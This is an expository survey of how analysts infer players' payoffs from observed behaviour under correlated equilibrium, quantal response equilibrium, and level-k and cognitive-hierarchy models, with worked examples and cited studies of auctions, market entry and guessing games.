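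Suppose an advertiser varied her bids over a week and got 100 clicks for $100. A constant high bid would have got her 120 clicks for $150, and a constant low bid would have got her 70 clicks for $50. If she does not regret passing up the high bid, the 20 extra clicks were not worth more than $50 to her, so a click is worth at most $2.50. If she does not regret passing up the low bid, the 30 clicks she would have lost were worth at least $50, so a click is worth at least $1.67. Allowing her $5 of regret widens the range to between $1.50 and $2.75. To get a single number, Nekipelov and colleagues take the value at which regret is lowest, which here is $2. (They measured regret in relative terms, but Nisan and Noti found that absolute amounts gave better estimates.) The analyst needs to know the rivals' bids, but does not need to know their values or assume that they also have low regret.

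Nisan and Noti observe that in games with two players and two actions each, the value with the lowest regret is always the Nash estimate. Ann earns 0.25x + 2.1 per round. She would have earned 0.6x by always playing U and 2.8 by always playing D. Her regret is the larger of these two amounts minus what she earned, and it is lowest where the two are equal, at x = 4.67. But her regret is negative for every x between 2.8 and 6, so low regret by itself gives no reason to single out 4.67.

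### Weighting values by regret

Nisan and Noti's own estimator does not pick the lowest point. It starts from a list of candidate values, each with a prior probability p(x). For every candidate, the analyst computes the regret the player would have had if that were her true value. Each candidate then gets a weight that falls exponentially with its regret, and the estimate is the weighted average:

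**x̂ = Σ x p(x) e^(−λ·regret(x)) / Σ p(x) e^(−λ·regret(x)).**

The λ here resembles precision, but it applies to regret over the whole record instead of to payoff differences in a single choice. When λ is zero, the estimate ignores behaviour and equals the prior average. As λ grows without limit, the estimate approaches the value with the lowest regret. Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ to one divided by the size of payoff difference that people would care about, perhaps 3% of a typical value in the game.

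Averaging matters because regret often rises faster on one side of its lowest point than on the other. In one example, a player has the same kind of choice as Ann. U pays an unknown x against L and nothing against R, while D pays 9 against L and 10 against R. The players chose UL 7% of the time, UR 4%, DL 61% and DR 28%. Regret is lowest at the Nash estimate of 13.7. It climbs steeply above that value, because the player often chose D against L and would have given up a lot by doing so. It climbs slowly below that value, so lower values are nearly as plausible. With λ at 3, the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10. The method was also more accurate than the alternatives tested across the data as a whole.

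The same frequencies show why it is useful to allow some regret. This player met L slightly less often when playing U than when playing D, so the exact inequalities for correlated equilibrium would require x to be at least 14.7 and at most 13.6, which no value can satisfy.

The method's weakness is that its estimates depend on λ and the prior however much data there is. Ann's frequencies are exact, yet with a uniform prior over x from 0 to 20, the estimate of x is 5.15 when λ is 1, 4.39 when λ is 3 and 4.55 when λ is 10. The estimate at λ = 1 is pulled upwards only because the candidate values extend to 20.

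### When the analyst does not know what the players knew

So far the players' payoffs have been fixed. In most markets they vary, and each firm knows its own costs but may know much or little about its rival's. The usual solution concept is Bayes Nash equilibrium, in which each player best-responds given her information. To use it, the analyst has to specify that information, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred payoffs.

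Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, illustrate this with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns an amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and it earns 0.5 less if its rival enters too. If each firm knows only its own draw, then in equilibrium each enters when its draw is above 0.2. This happens 40% of the time, so both enter in 16% of markets. Some of these firms regret entering because their rival did too.

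Now an analyst assumes that the firms knew each other's draws. Under that assumption, both enter only when both can profit from sharing the market. For this to happen 16% of the time, each firm must be able to profit alongside a rival with probability 0.4, which implies that a rival lowers its profit by only 0.2. This inferred effect is less than half the true one because the analyst attributes to weak competition some joint entry that happened because the firms didn't know each other's draws.

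Bayes correlated equilibrium, developed by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, protects against this error. It can be described using an imaginary mediator who knows everyone's payoffs and privately suggests an action to each player. A joint distribution of payoffs and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if the payoffs occur with their true frequencies and no player, knowing her own payoff and suggestion, can gain by choosing a different action. Bergemann and Morris proved that these distributions are exactly the ones that Bayes Nash equilibrium could produce under some assumption about what else the players knew. The analyst still assumes that players best-respond with correct beliefs, but need not specify the information behind those beliefs. In the entry example, the method puts the effect of a rival between −1 and −0.33. This range includes the true −0.5 and excludes the mistaken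 −0.2, although −1 is merely the largest negative effect that Magnolfi and Roncoroni allowed.

They then applied the method to three kinds of supermarket chain in 484 local markets in northern and central Italy. The table gives 95% confidence ranges for how much each kind reduces its rivals' profits, measured in standard deviations of the part of profit that the analyst cannot see.

| Effect on rivals' profits of entry by | Any information allowed | Firms know each other's payoffs |
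|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 |
| Italian groups | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 |
| French groups | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 |

Competition could be more than twice as damaging as the standard assumption allows. The right-hand ranges, which use the stronger assumption, also extend closer to zero than the left-hand ones. If that assumption were true, it should only narrow the ranges. Magnolfi and Roncoroni say that this could be sampling error or a sign that the stronger assumption is false.

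The assumption about what firms know also affects policy predictions. One study examined the effect of removing large shopping malls from eight small markets that had a mall but no supermarket. If firms know each other's payoffs, the highest probability that at least two kinds of chain enter rises by between 7 and 40 percentage points. If the model allows any information, the change lies between a fall of 42 points and a rise of 24. More data would help only partly, since fixing the payoffs at their best-fitting values narrowed the predictions by about 30% on average. More variation in conditions can narrow the ranges for the payoffs themselves. In a simulation with a true effect of −1, the range shrank from [−2.19, −0.82] to [−1.06, −0.88] when the conditions specific to each firm varied three times as widely.

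Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2021), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, do the same for auctions. They use a linear program to test whether the values in a candidate distribution can be matched to the observed bids so that no bidder would gain by changing her bid, and they keep every candidate that passes. They tried this on advertising auctions for 13 search terms on Bing, with values on a scale from 0 to 20. The 95% interval for the top bidder's average value was quite informative for one term (4.88 to 7.35) but covered almost the whole scale for another (1 to 20).

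Syrgkanis and colleagues narrowed their estimates by also assuming that values follow a truncated bell curve, which shrank one bidder's interval of 1.11–4.58 to a single value, 2.01. Even the wider intervals rely on an assumption they added to keep the computation manageable, that a bidder's value is unrelated to her rivals' bids once her own bid is known. In 584 two-bidder auctions of offshore oil tracts, where the oil is worth the same to both bidders but neither knows how much, even the bell curve assumption left an average value of anything from about zero to about $4,000 an acre.

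### Whether people play this way

One objection is that people may ignore shared signals, and the experiments that Friedman and colleagues review give it some support. In one study of Chicken, subjects followed recommendations when their opponents were computers programmed to follow theirs. In another, subjects did so when the recommended pattern paid more than the Nash equilibria. In a third experiment, with a different game, only a small and shrinking share of subjects chose to use the signalling device.

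For inferring values, though, it matters little whether people obey signals. The inequalities require only that no player could do better by switching from an action, given what the others usually do when that player takes it, whatever produced the pattern. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested for correlated play without signals or communication. Their 274 subjects played repeated 50-round games with a fixed partner, while the screen showed how well each action had done or would have done. In one game, each player had three actions, and three of the combinations paid both players nothing. Subjects learned to avoid these combinations without being told how, landing on them only 15% to 22% of the time in the last 30 rounds, depending on the version, compared with a third of the time under independent Nash play. Even in the best version, however, only 43% of pairs had average payoffs that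 a correlated equilibrium could produce, compared with 11% if payoffs had been scattered at random.

The results for Chicken were more mixed. When subjects saw little beyond what each of their actions would have earned, most pairs settled into one player going and the other waiting. An analyst who knew every payoff except the 600 for going alone could apply the inequalities to the row players' choices and infer a value between 518 and 1,143, a wide range that contains the true value. When subjects could also see the payoffs and their partner's choices, both waited 58% of the time. Both waiting is not an equilibrium of the single round, because each player could have earned 100 more by going. No value satisfies the inequalities in this case, because they require the unknown payoff to be at least 642 and at most 524.

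These players were probably giving up a gain in one round to keep their partner's cooperation in the next. Regret doesn't account for this motive because it holds the partner's recorded actions fixed, as if the partner would have kept waiting even if the player had gone first every time. An analyst who still chose the payoff with the lowest regret would get about 544 and underestimate how much the players cared about going first.

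## Inferring values under quantal response equilibrium

Ann plays U 30% of the time. The Nash calculation did not use that figure, but quantal response equilibrium (QRE) does. QRE assumes that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, so the 30% is evidence of how much worse U is for her than D.

In its general form, each player adds a random error, zero on average, to the expected payoff of each action and chooses the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, this gives the logit rule from the first section. For any number of actions, the rule is

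**P(j) = exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),**

where uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j. That payoff depends on how often the other players choose each of their actions, and their frequencies depend in turn on this player's. McKelvey and Palfrey defined a QRE as a set of frequencies at which every player's rule holds at once, and proved that one always exists. As λ grows without limit, the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium, and in almost every game it singles out one Nash equilibrium even where there are several.

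### Noisy choices and correct beliefs

QRE assumes both that choices are noisy and that each player correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action, including by mistake. Either assumption could be true without the other.

Suppose that L is the better action for Ben and that he plays R 40% of the time by mistake. In a QRE, Ann knows this, and b is 0.6. If she still made mistakes herself but assumed that Ben made none, b would be 1. With λ at 1, her 30% would then imply an x of 1.15, compared with 3.25 if her belief is correct. The noise is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the second claim, that beliefs are correct. Friedman and Ward's subjects stated biased beliefs, which is evidence against that claim.

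Expecting other people's choices to be noisy can also change behaviour a great deal. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a sum of money, and both receive the lower sum, with a bonus for whoever named it and a penalty for the other. In Nash equilibrium both name the smallest sum allowed, because each wants to undercut the other. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that in some versions the logit equilibrium puts almost all choices near the largest sum. If others sometimes name high sums, a person who names a very low one gives up a lot of money for a small bonus. An analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium would have to explain the high sums in some other way, perhaps as goodwill.

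Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observe that an error could be a miscalculation or something the player wants that the model leaves out. Both interpretations predict the same frequencies, but they give x different meanings. If Ann miscalculates, x is what she wants and she sometimes fails to act on it. If her wants vary from day to day, she was right to play U on the days she played it, and x is only an average.

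QRE also keeps the assumption that Ann and Ben choose independently. Haile and colleagues note that an analyst can test this assumption, and Ann and Ben's joint frequencies fail the test. The analyst therefore has reason to doubt all the values of x below, but they still show how the method works.

### Ann's payoff at different precisions

With b at 0.6, the formula from the first section becomes

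x = [2.8 + ln(0.30/0.70)/λ] / 0.6 = 4.67 − 1.41/λ.

| Precision λ | Inferred x |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 4.53 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 4.67 |

The inferred value is below the Nash value at every finite precision, because Ann plays U less than half the time. If she played U 90% of the time, the inferred value at λ = 1 would be 8.33. If she played it exactly 50% of the time, the inferred value would be 4.67 at any precision.

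The choice of λ can even reverse the preferences we infer for Ann from the same 30%. At λ = 1, she prefers U (3.25) to D (2) when Ben plays L. At λ = 0.5, she prefers D whatever Ben does, so every play of U is a mistake.

If the analyst knew none of Ann's payoffs, the problem of scale from the first section would return, because the logit rule uses payoffs only after multiplying them by λ. A wrong λ would then scale all her inferred payoffs by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged. Comparisons between people would suffer more, because if each person may have a different λ, the analyst can't tell whether Ann cares twice as much as Ben about the outcome or is just twice as precise.

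Virk and colleagues tested how a wrong assumption about noise affects the inferred payoffs, using simulated games with ten actions per player and 10,000 observations. The payoffs depended on five unknown weights, which formed a vector of length 1, and the noise had a temperature (1/λ) of 2. Given the true temperature, an established method estimated the weights with an error of 0.14. The error rose to 0.50 when the method assumed a temperature of 1 and to 1.04 when it assumed 4, almost exactly the errors that would come from halving or doubling every weight. Virk and colleagues' own method estimates the temperature, and its error was only 0.12, but they gave it the true length of the vector. When they gave it the wrong length in another simulation, it still recovered the relative sizes of the weights well.

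A known money payment can supply the missing scale. Suppose an experimenter pays Ann 1 extra unit whenever she plays U, and Ben still plays L 60% of the time. Her expected payoff from U rises by 1, so the logarithm of her odds of playing U, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by λ. If she now plays U 54% of the time, the logarithm has risen by 1, so λ is 1 and x is 3.25. If she plays U only 41% of the time, λ is 0.5 and x is 1.84. In practice Ben would probably react to the change in Ann's play, and the analyst would use his new frequency to calculate her expected payoffs with the payment. The method assumes that the payment doesn't change how carefully Ann chooses, and that an extra unit of money is worth the same to her whatever else she earns.

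### What mistakes reveal

Noise also provides information that perfect choices would not. Suppose Ann's true x is 1. If she never made mistakes, she would never play U, and the analyst would learn only that x is at most 4.67. With λ at 1, she plays U 10% of the time, and an analyst who knows λ can infer from this rate that x is 1.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a method for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds, such as a shopper reacting to prices or an attacker reacting to security patrols. Because followers see the leader's strategy, the analyst doesn't need to assume that they guess it correctly, and the only QRE assumption still needed is the one about noise.

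In one of their examples, the follower gets 0.9 from a first action and 1 from a second, whatever the leader does. The leader's payoffs are very different:

| Leader's payoff | Follower takes first action | Follower takes second action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader plays B | −99 | 1.1 |

A perfectly rational follower never takes the first action, so the leader should play B. But at a precision of 8, which Wu and colleagues use in most of their simulations, a noisy follower takes the first action 31% of the time. Against this follower, B loses the leader about 30 on average, while A earns about 32. The leader can also use the observed frequencies and the precision to calculate the difference between the follower's two payoffs: ln(0.31/0.69)/8 ≈ −0.1.

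If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact frequencies, Wu and colleagues prove that m different leader strategies are enough to recover the follower's payoffs, however many actions the follower has. The simplest choice is to play each of the m actions in turn. As in Ann's case, the method cannot detect an amount added to all the follower's payoffs for a given leader action. When the leader sees only individual choices, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to

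m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower actions, ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest response, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and the error in the payoffs is ε/λ. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Payoffs are easiest to infer when choices are moderately noisy. At low precision, payoff differences barely affect choices. At high precision, the follower almost never takes the worse actions, so the data contain little information about how much worse they are. For a choice between two options with a known precision λ, a short calculation shows that the payoff difference is easiest to measure when the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, learning was slower at low precision and less reliable at high precision.

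They assume that the analyst already knows λ, and take its value from experiments with people, where estimates run from 4 to 16 on payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. This fourfold range in λ produces a fourfold range in the inferred payoff differences. They tested the method only on artificial games because they could not get data on human behaviour in security games.

### Why QRE can fit any behaviour in one game

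So far the errors have followed the logit form. Haile and colleagues showed that without this assumption, QRE places almost no restriction on behaviour in a single game. In any game with a finite number of players and actions where everyone moves once, at the same time, any frequencies that give every action some chance of being played are a QRE for some error distributions with an average of zero. This is still true if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must be identically distributed, but not if they must be both.

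Ann's game shows how the proof works for two actions. Suppose x is 1. Because Ben plays L 60% of the time, U is worth 0.6 to Ann and D is worth 2.8, so U is worse by 2.2. Let the error on D always be zero, and let the error on U be 4.4 with probability 0.3 and −1.89 with probability 0.7, which averages zero. After adding the errors, U is worth more than D only when its error is 4.4, so Ann plays U 30% of the time.

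Now suppose x is 10. U is worth 6, which is 3.2 more than D. Let the error on U be zero, and let the error on D be 6.4 with probability 0.7 and −14.93 with probability 0.3. Ann now plays D 70% of the time, so the predicted behaviour is the same as before. The analyst can construct errors for Ben in the same way. (Haile and colleagues use errors with only two possible values to keep the proof simple, and had shown in an earlier draft that smooth distributions work too.)

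The analyst can construct errors with identical distributions using a circular dial of numbers. A random spin determines the error on D, and the error on U is the number a fixed distance further round. Each error is equally likely to land anywhere on the dial, so their distributions are identical. The error on U is larger unless the extra distance carries it past the highest number and back to the low ones. The analyst can choose the size of the dial so that this wrapping happens as often as needed, and can make the distance large enough to outweigh any gap in payoffs.

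Haile and colleagues were criticising the practice of treating a good fit in one game as evidence for QRE, not QRE itself. They also say that the implication for unknown payoffs matters little in laboratory work on QRE, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. But it is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer values. If every x fits the data equally well, any estimate of x comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions about the errors.

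### Assumptions that make the data informative

The usual remedy is to assume that errors are independent and identically distributed. With two actions, each error is then equally likely to be the larger, so Ann must choose the better action more than half the time. Since she plays U 30% of the time, U must be the worse action, and x is below 4.67. Her frequencies don't narrow x any further. Even the logit rule allows every x below 4.67 if λ can take any value, so in this game the logit form helps only an analyst who knows something about λ.

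The logit rule is more restrictive when players have three or more actions, because a single λ then has to fit several ratios. It also treats near-copies of an option oddly. If someone is equally likely to choose either of two options and we add a near-copy of the first, the rule gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the combined probability of the first option and its copy rises from one half to two thirds. An analyst who listed the two versions as one option would infer that the person prefers it to the alternative, when she likes both equally.

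Goeree and colleagues responded to an earlier draft of the theorem by placing conditions directly on behaviour instead of on the errors. In a *regular* QRE, every action has some chance of being played, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. Players choose an action more often if its expected payoff rises while the others stay the same, and they choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

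A version of matching pennies shows how much regular QRE rules out. One player wants the two choices to match, and the other wants them to differ. The first player gets 9 for matching on Up and Left, 1 for matching on Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. In a regular QRE, the first player must play Up at least half the time, and the second must play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies satisfy both conditions. If the payoff of 9 rises, the first player must play Up more often, which Ochs's subjects did but Nash equilibrium does not allow. A later paper, *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, narrows the predictions further by adding symmetry conditions across players and actions.

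For Ann, though, a regular QRE again implies only that x is below 4.67. The condition that people choose better actions more often can also fail for ordinary errors. Goeree and colleagues describe three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the errors on the first vary widely and those on the other two are tiny. Someone with these errors often chooses the first option and almost never the second, although the second is worth more. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way, but if someone did, an analyst who relied on the condition would rank her values wrongly.

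Errors may also grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues note that a 25-cent mistake is unlikely when pennies are at stake but common when hundreds of dollars are. A rule that allows for this makes the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the ratio of their payoffs, raised to some power, rather than on the difference between them. If the power is 1, Ann's 30% implies an x of exactly 2. In one experiment, choices were no less variable when the payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, which favours this rule over the logit.

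Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across related games, assuming that each player's errors have the same distribution in all of them. Under this assumption, if the expected payoff of only one action rises, the player must choose it more often. If the experimenter instead removes one action while keeping the opponents' behaviour fixed, the player should choose each remaining action at least as often as before. Observing a player with all three of her actions, and then with each pair of them, gives nine such restrictions, which hold whatever the shape of the error distribution.

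Most of the evidence suggests that errors do not stay the same from game to game. Haile and colleagues cite one formal test, which rejected the idea that they do, and a comparison across several games in which a single distribution predicted behaviour poorly. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. In an experiment on the traveller's dilemma, however, one distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. Errors may also differ between two players in the same game. In one set of two-by-two games, the logit QRE did not fit when both players had to have the same λ. An analyst who estimated λ from Ben's choices could therefore be wrong to apply it to Ann's.

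### Recovering rewards from entropy-regularised games

Computer scientists derive the same logit rule by assuming that each player maximises expected payoff plus an entropy bonus, weighted by 1/λ, for spreading choices evenly. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, adding this bonus leaves exactly one equilibrium, the logit QRE. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that having a single equilibrium removes uncertainty about which one the players have reached. Other games can still have several logit equilibria when precision is high.

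In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) established when payoffs in a zero-sum game can be recovered from play in a quantal response equilibrium. They assume that λ is known and that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Taking logarithms turns the logit rule into linear equations, one for each action except one reference action per player. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations. The weights are unique if and only if the number of linearly independent equations equals the number of weights.

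Recovering the payoffs therefore depends heavily on the features. If each player has ten actions, the game has 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so an analyst who puts no restrictions on the payoffs cannot recover them from any amount of data. The zero-sum assumption also helps, because it lets the analyst learn about one player's payoffs from the other player's choices.

Liao and colleagues simulated both situations, with up to a million observations. With two weights and enough independent equations, the estimated payoffs approached the true ones at the usual statistical rate, with the error falling tenfold for every hundredfold increase in data. With six weights and too few independent equations, the estimated payoffs did not approach the true ones, although the behaviour they predicted did approach the true behaviour. Feik and colleagues' warning about models that predict well with the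 wrong parameters therefore applies even when every assumption of the model is true.

The method also extends to games that unfold over several steps, where a choice depends on its future consequences as well as its immediate reward. The analyst first infers the total value of each action and then subtracts the part that comes from later steps. In a simulation with six steps, ten times as much data reduced the error in predicted behaviour by two thirds, but the error in the inferred rewards by only about 40%.

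The results don't carry over directly to people who care about one another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies agents who may value others' rewards as well as their own, and infers their rewards from their behaviour in different groups. Even when the analyst knows how altruistic an agent is, two sets of conditions that would determine a purely selfish agent's rewards can leave an altruist's ambiguous. Observing every agent in two groups that differ in the right way can determine the rewards up to a constant.

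Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, drop the zero-sum assumption, take the distribution of the errors as known, and ask how much a rival's behaviour has to vary to identify a firm's payoffs. A firm's choices against one pattern of rival behaviour reveal only its average payoff across the rival's actions. With M possible market conditions and B possible rival actions, the analyst needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) patterns, rounded up, which is three when M and B are both 2. If the payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, the analyst also needs a change in how actions affect future market conditions.

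Meeting these requirements may still leave the payoffs very poorly measured. Rivals who enter 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time count as three different patterns, but they are so similar that learning anything from the differences would take an enormous sample. Liu and Lin found a similar problem in data on American Airlines and Southwest, where Southwest was active in 95.4% of 2,204 observations of routes by quarter. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the range of American's observed behaviour. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much data.

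## Inferring values under level-k reasoning

All three equilibrium concepts so far require Ann's beliefs about Ben to be correct. Level-k reasoning drops this requirement, so she may be wrong about him. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 play, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 play, and so on.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, a player at level k expects a mixture of all the levels below hers. If f(h) is the true share of people at level h, she believes that share to be

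f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

for each h below k, and zero for her own level and above. She is therefore right about the relative numbers of the people she considers, but leaves out everyone who thinks as far ahead as she does. Camerer and colleagues assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so one number, the average level τ, determines all the shares.

Neither model assumes equilibrium, because players' beliefs need not match what others actually do. A level-2 player in the level-k model expects to meet only level-1 players, even if half of her opponents are at level 2. If she saw how they really play, she might want to change her action. An analyst can therefore work out each level's behaviour in turn, starting from level 0, without having to find choices and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

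### Guessing a number

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a given multiple of the average won 20 Deutschmarks, about 13 dollars. If the multiple is two thirds, someone who expects the others to average 50 should name about 33, and someone who expects them to name 33 should name about 22. A level-k player, who takes k such steps, should name 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. These numbers shrink towards zero as k grows, and everyone naming zero is the only Nash equilibrium.

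Nobody named zero in the first round when the multiple was one half or two thirds. Almost half of the choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most 10% were at level 3 or above. Thinking further ahead would not have helped. With a multiple of one half, the best number was about 13.5, close to the level-2 choice of 12.5, and a player who named zero would have lost.

Everyone in this game wanted the same prize, so a person who named 33 was as keen to win as one who named 22. They named different numbers because they had different beliefs about what the others would do. An analyst who assumed equilibrium play would have to suppose that both wanted something besides the prize.

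The groups played four rounds, and the numbers they chose fell towards zero. But when Nagel used the previous round's average as the starting point for each choice, the most common depth of reasoning was still two steps. People can therefore approach an equilibrium over time without reasoning any more deeply.

### Ann at different levels

Suppose that a level-0 Ben plays L and R equally often, and that Ann's precision λ is 1, as in the main QRE example. A level-1 Ann then has a belief b of 0.5, and the formula gives

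x = [4 − 2(0.5) − 0.847] / 0.5 = **4.31**.

A level-2 Ann has to work out what a level-1 Ben would do against an Ann who chooses at random. That depends on Ben's payoffs, which the analyst doesn't know. If L is Ben's better reply, she is sure of L, b is 1, and x is 4 − 2 − 0.847 = **1.15**. If R is his better reply, she is sure of R, and she expects 0 from U and 4 from D whatever x is. Her choices then reveal nothing about x. (They do reveal something about her precision. At λ = 1 she would play U only 2% of the time, so playing it 30% of the time would require a λ of about 0.21.)

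Ben's own choices may show which action is his better reply to random play. If he is at level 1 and chooses the better action more often than the worse one, L must be the better reply, because he plays it 60% of the time. But he then plays R by mistake the other 40% of the time. A level-2 Ann who allows for these mistakes correctly expects L 60% of the time, and the inferred value of x is again 3.25, as under QRE. So the analyst has to decide what Ann believes about Ben's errors as well as how many steps ahead she thinks.

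In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 Ann believes that Ben could be level 0 or level 1. If the two levels are equally common and a level-1 Ben always plays L, she believes he plays L with probability 0.75, and the inferred x is 2.20. If a level-1 Ben always plays R, that probability is 0.25 and the inferred x is 10.61. Her choices now provide information about x in both cases, because she no longer rules out L.

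If many people play Ann's role, the 30% may come from a mixture of levels. Suppose half are at level 1 and half are at level 2 and sure of L. An x of 1.94 then produces 30% overall. The analyst cannot find this value by inferring x at each level and averaging the results, which gives 2.73.

The same record gives these results under the four assumptions:

| Assumption | Ann's belief that Ben plays L | Precision λ | Inferred x |
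|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.60 | Infinite | 4.67 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.83 when she plays U, 0.50 when she plays D | Infinite | 2.8 to 6 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.60 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Level-k, Ann at level 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 4.31 |
| Level-k, Ann at level 2 and sure of L | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Level-k, Ann at level 2 and sure of R | 0 | 1 | Any value |

Ann prefers the outcome (U, L) to (D, R) if x is 4.31, but not if it is 3.25. If x is 1.15, she prefers to play D whatever Ben does. The level-1 value of 4.31 is close to the Nash value of 4.67 only because two differences nearly cancel. Lowering the probability she assigns to Ben playing L from 0.6 to 0.5 raises x from 4.67 to 6, and allowing for noise then lowers it by 1.69.

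### Why the level-0 rule matters most

Every higher level builds on level 0, so an error there affects all of them. If a level-0 Ben played L 70% of the time instead of 50%, the x we infer for a level-1 Ann would fall from 4.31 to 2.50. If he played it 30% of the time, x would rise to 8.51. The level-0 rule matters even if nobody actually follows it, because level 0 exists mainly in the minds of players at higher levels. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, call the choice of this rule the key to the model's explanatory power, yet they estimate that at most 4% of people follow it in three of their four data sets.

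Analysts usually assume that a level-0 player plays uniformly at random, choosing every action equally often. This rule has the advantage that the analyst can fix it before looking at the data. But it ignores payoffs, so the choices of anyone who follows it contain no information about her values. People who don't think about their opponents may still consider their own payoffs, and an analyst who assumes uniform play discards the information their choices contain about their values.

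Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, therefore propose a level-0 rule that responds to payoffs, called quantal-linear4. It combines four simple criteria with uniform play. Each criterion gives every action j a score m(j):

- **Maximum:** the highest payoff the player could get from the action.
- **Minimum:** the lowest payoff she could get from it.
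- **Fairness:** the smallest gap between the players' payoffs that the action makes possible, counted as a negative number.
- **Efficiency:** the largest total payoff that the action makes possible.

The player responds to each score through the logit rule, with a precision λ₀ that can differ from the precision of higher levels. The probability of action j is then

**P(j) = w₀/n + Σ w_d · exp(λ₀ m_d(j)) / Σₖ exp(λ₀ m_d(k)),**

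where n is the number of actions, the first sum runs over the four criteria d, and the weights, including w₀ for uniform play, are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An earlier version had players choose the best action on each criterion without error. A small change in a value then either left the prediction unchanged or made it jump, which is awkward for an analyst searching for the value that fits best. The logit version changes smoothly.

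Under this rule, even a level-0 Ann can reveal x. If she looks only at the highest payoff, she compares x with 4, and if λ₀ is 1, her 30% implies that x is 3.15. If she looks only at the lowest payoff, she compares 0 with 2 as long as x is positive, and we learn nothing more about x. The analyst must estimate the weights as well as the values, and the fairness and efficiency scores also require Ben's payoffs. Chui and colleagues nevertheless found that the level-0 rule mattered more for recovering known values than the choice of strategic model.

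### Auctions with mistaken bidders

Crawford and Iriberri brought level-k reasoning to auctions and considered two level-0 rules. A random level-0 bidder is equally likely to make any bid in the feasible range, and a truthful one bids what her own information suggests the object is worth.

In some auctions, wrong beliefs do not distort the inferred values. In the earlier auction with three bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 30, each bidder offers two thirds of her value in equilibrium. A level-1 bidder expects the others' bids to be spread evenly between 0 and 30, under either level-0 rule, and a level-2 bidder expects them to be spread evenly between 0 and 20. For both, the best reply is also to bid two thirds of their value. An analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium and multiplies every bid by 1.5 therefore gets the right values, even though level-1 bidders expect some bids above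 20, which nobody makes. Because level-k reasoning predicts the same bids as equilibrium here, it cannot explain why people in such an auction would bid 0.8 of their value.

The results differ when values are not spread evenly. Suppose there are two bidders and low values are more common, so that the chance of a value below v is √(v/30). In equilibrium, each bids a third of her value. A level-1 bidder, who expects random bids between 0 and 30, bids half of hers. If everyone is at level 1, the ratio G(b)/g(b) in the Nash formula is 2b, so the analyst infers a value of 3b from each bid and overestimates every value by 50%. For example, a bidder with a value of 12 bids 6, and the analyst infers 18. If high values were more common instead, so that the chance of a value below v was (v/30)², the inferred values would be 25% too low.

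Mistaken beliefs also offer an explanation of the winner's curse, the tendency of winners to overpay when an object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Suppose four companies bid for an oil field. Each has a private estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within $6 million of the true value, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Crawford and Iriberri's formulas then give these bids:

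| Bidder | What she expects of the others | Her bid |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | They allow for the curse, as she does | Her estimate minus $3 million |
| Level 1 | They bid at random | Her estimate |
| Level 2 | They bid their full estimates | Her estimate minus $4 million |

In equilibrium a bidder wins only when the others' estimates are lower than hers, which suggests that hers is too high, so she bids below it. A level-1 bidder thinks the other bids are random, so she infers nothing about the field's value from winning and bids her estimate. If all four bidders are at level 1, the winner pays on average $1.2 million more than the field is worth. An analyst who assumes equilibrium adds $3 million to each of their bids to recover the estimates, and so overvalues the field by $3 million on average.

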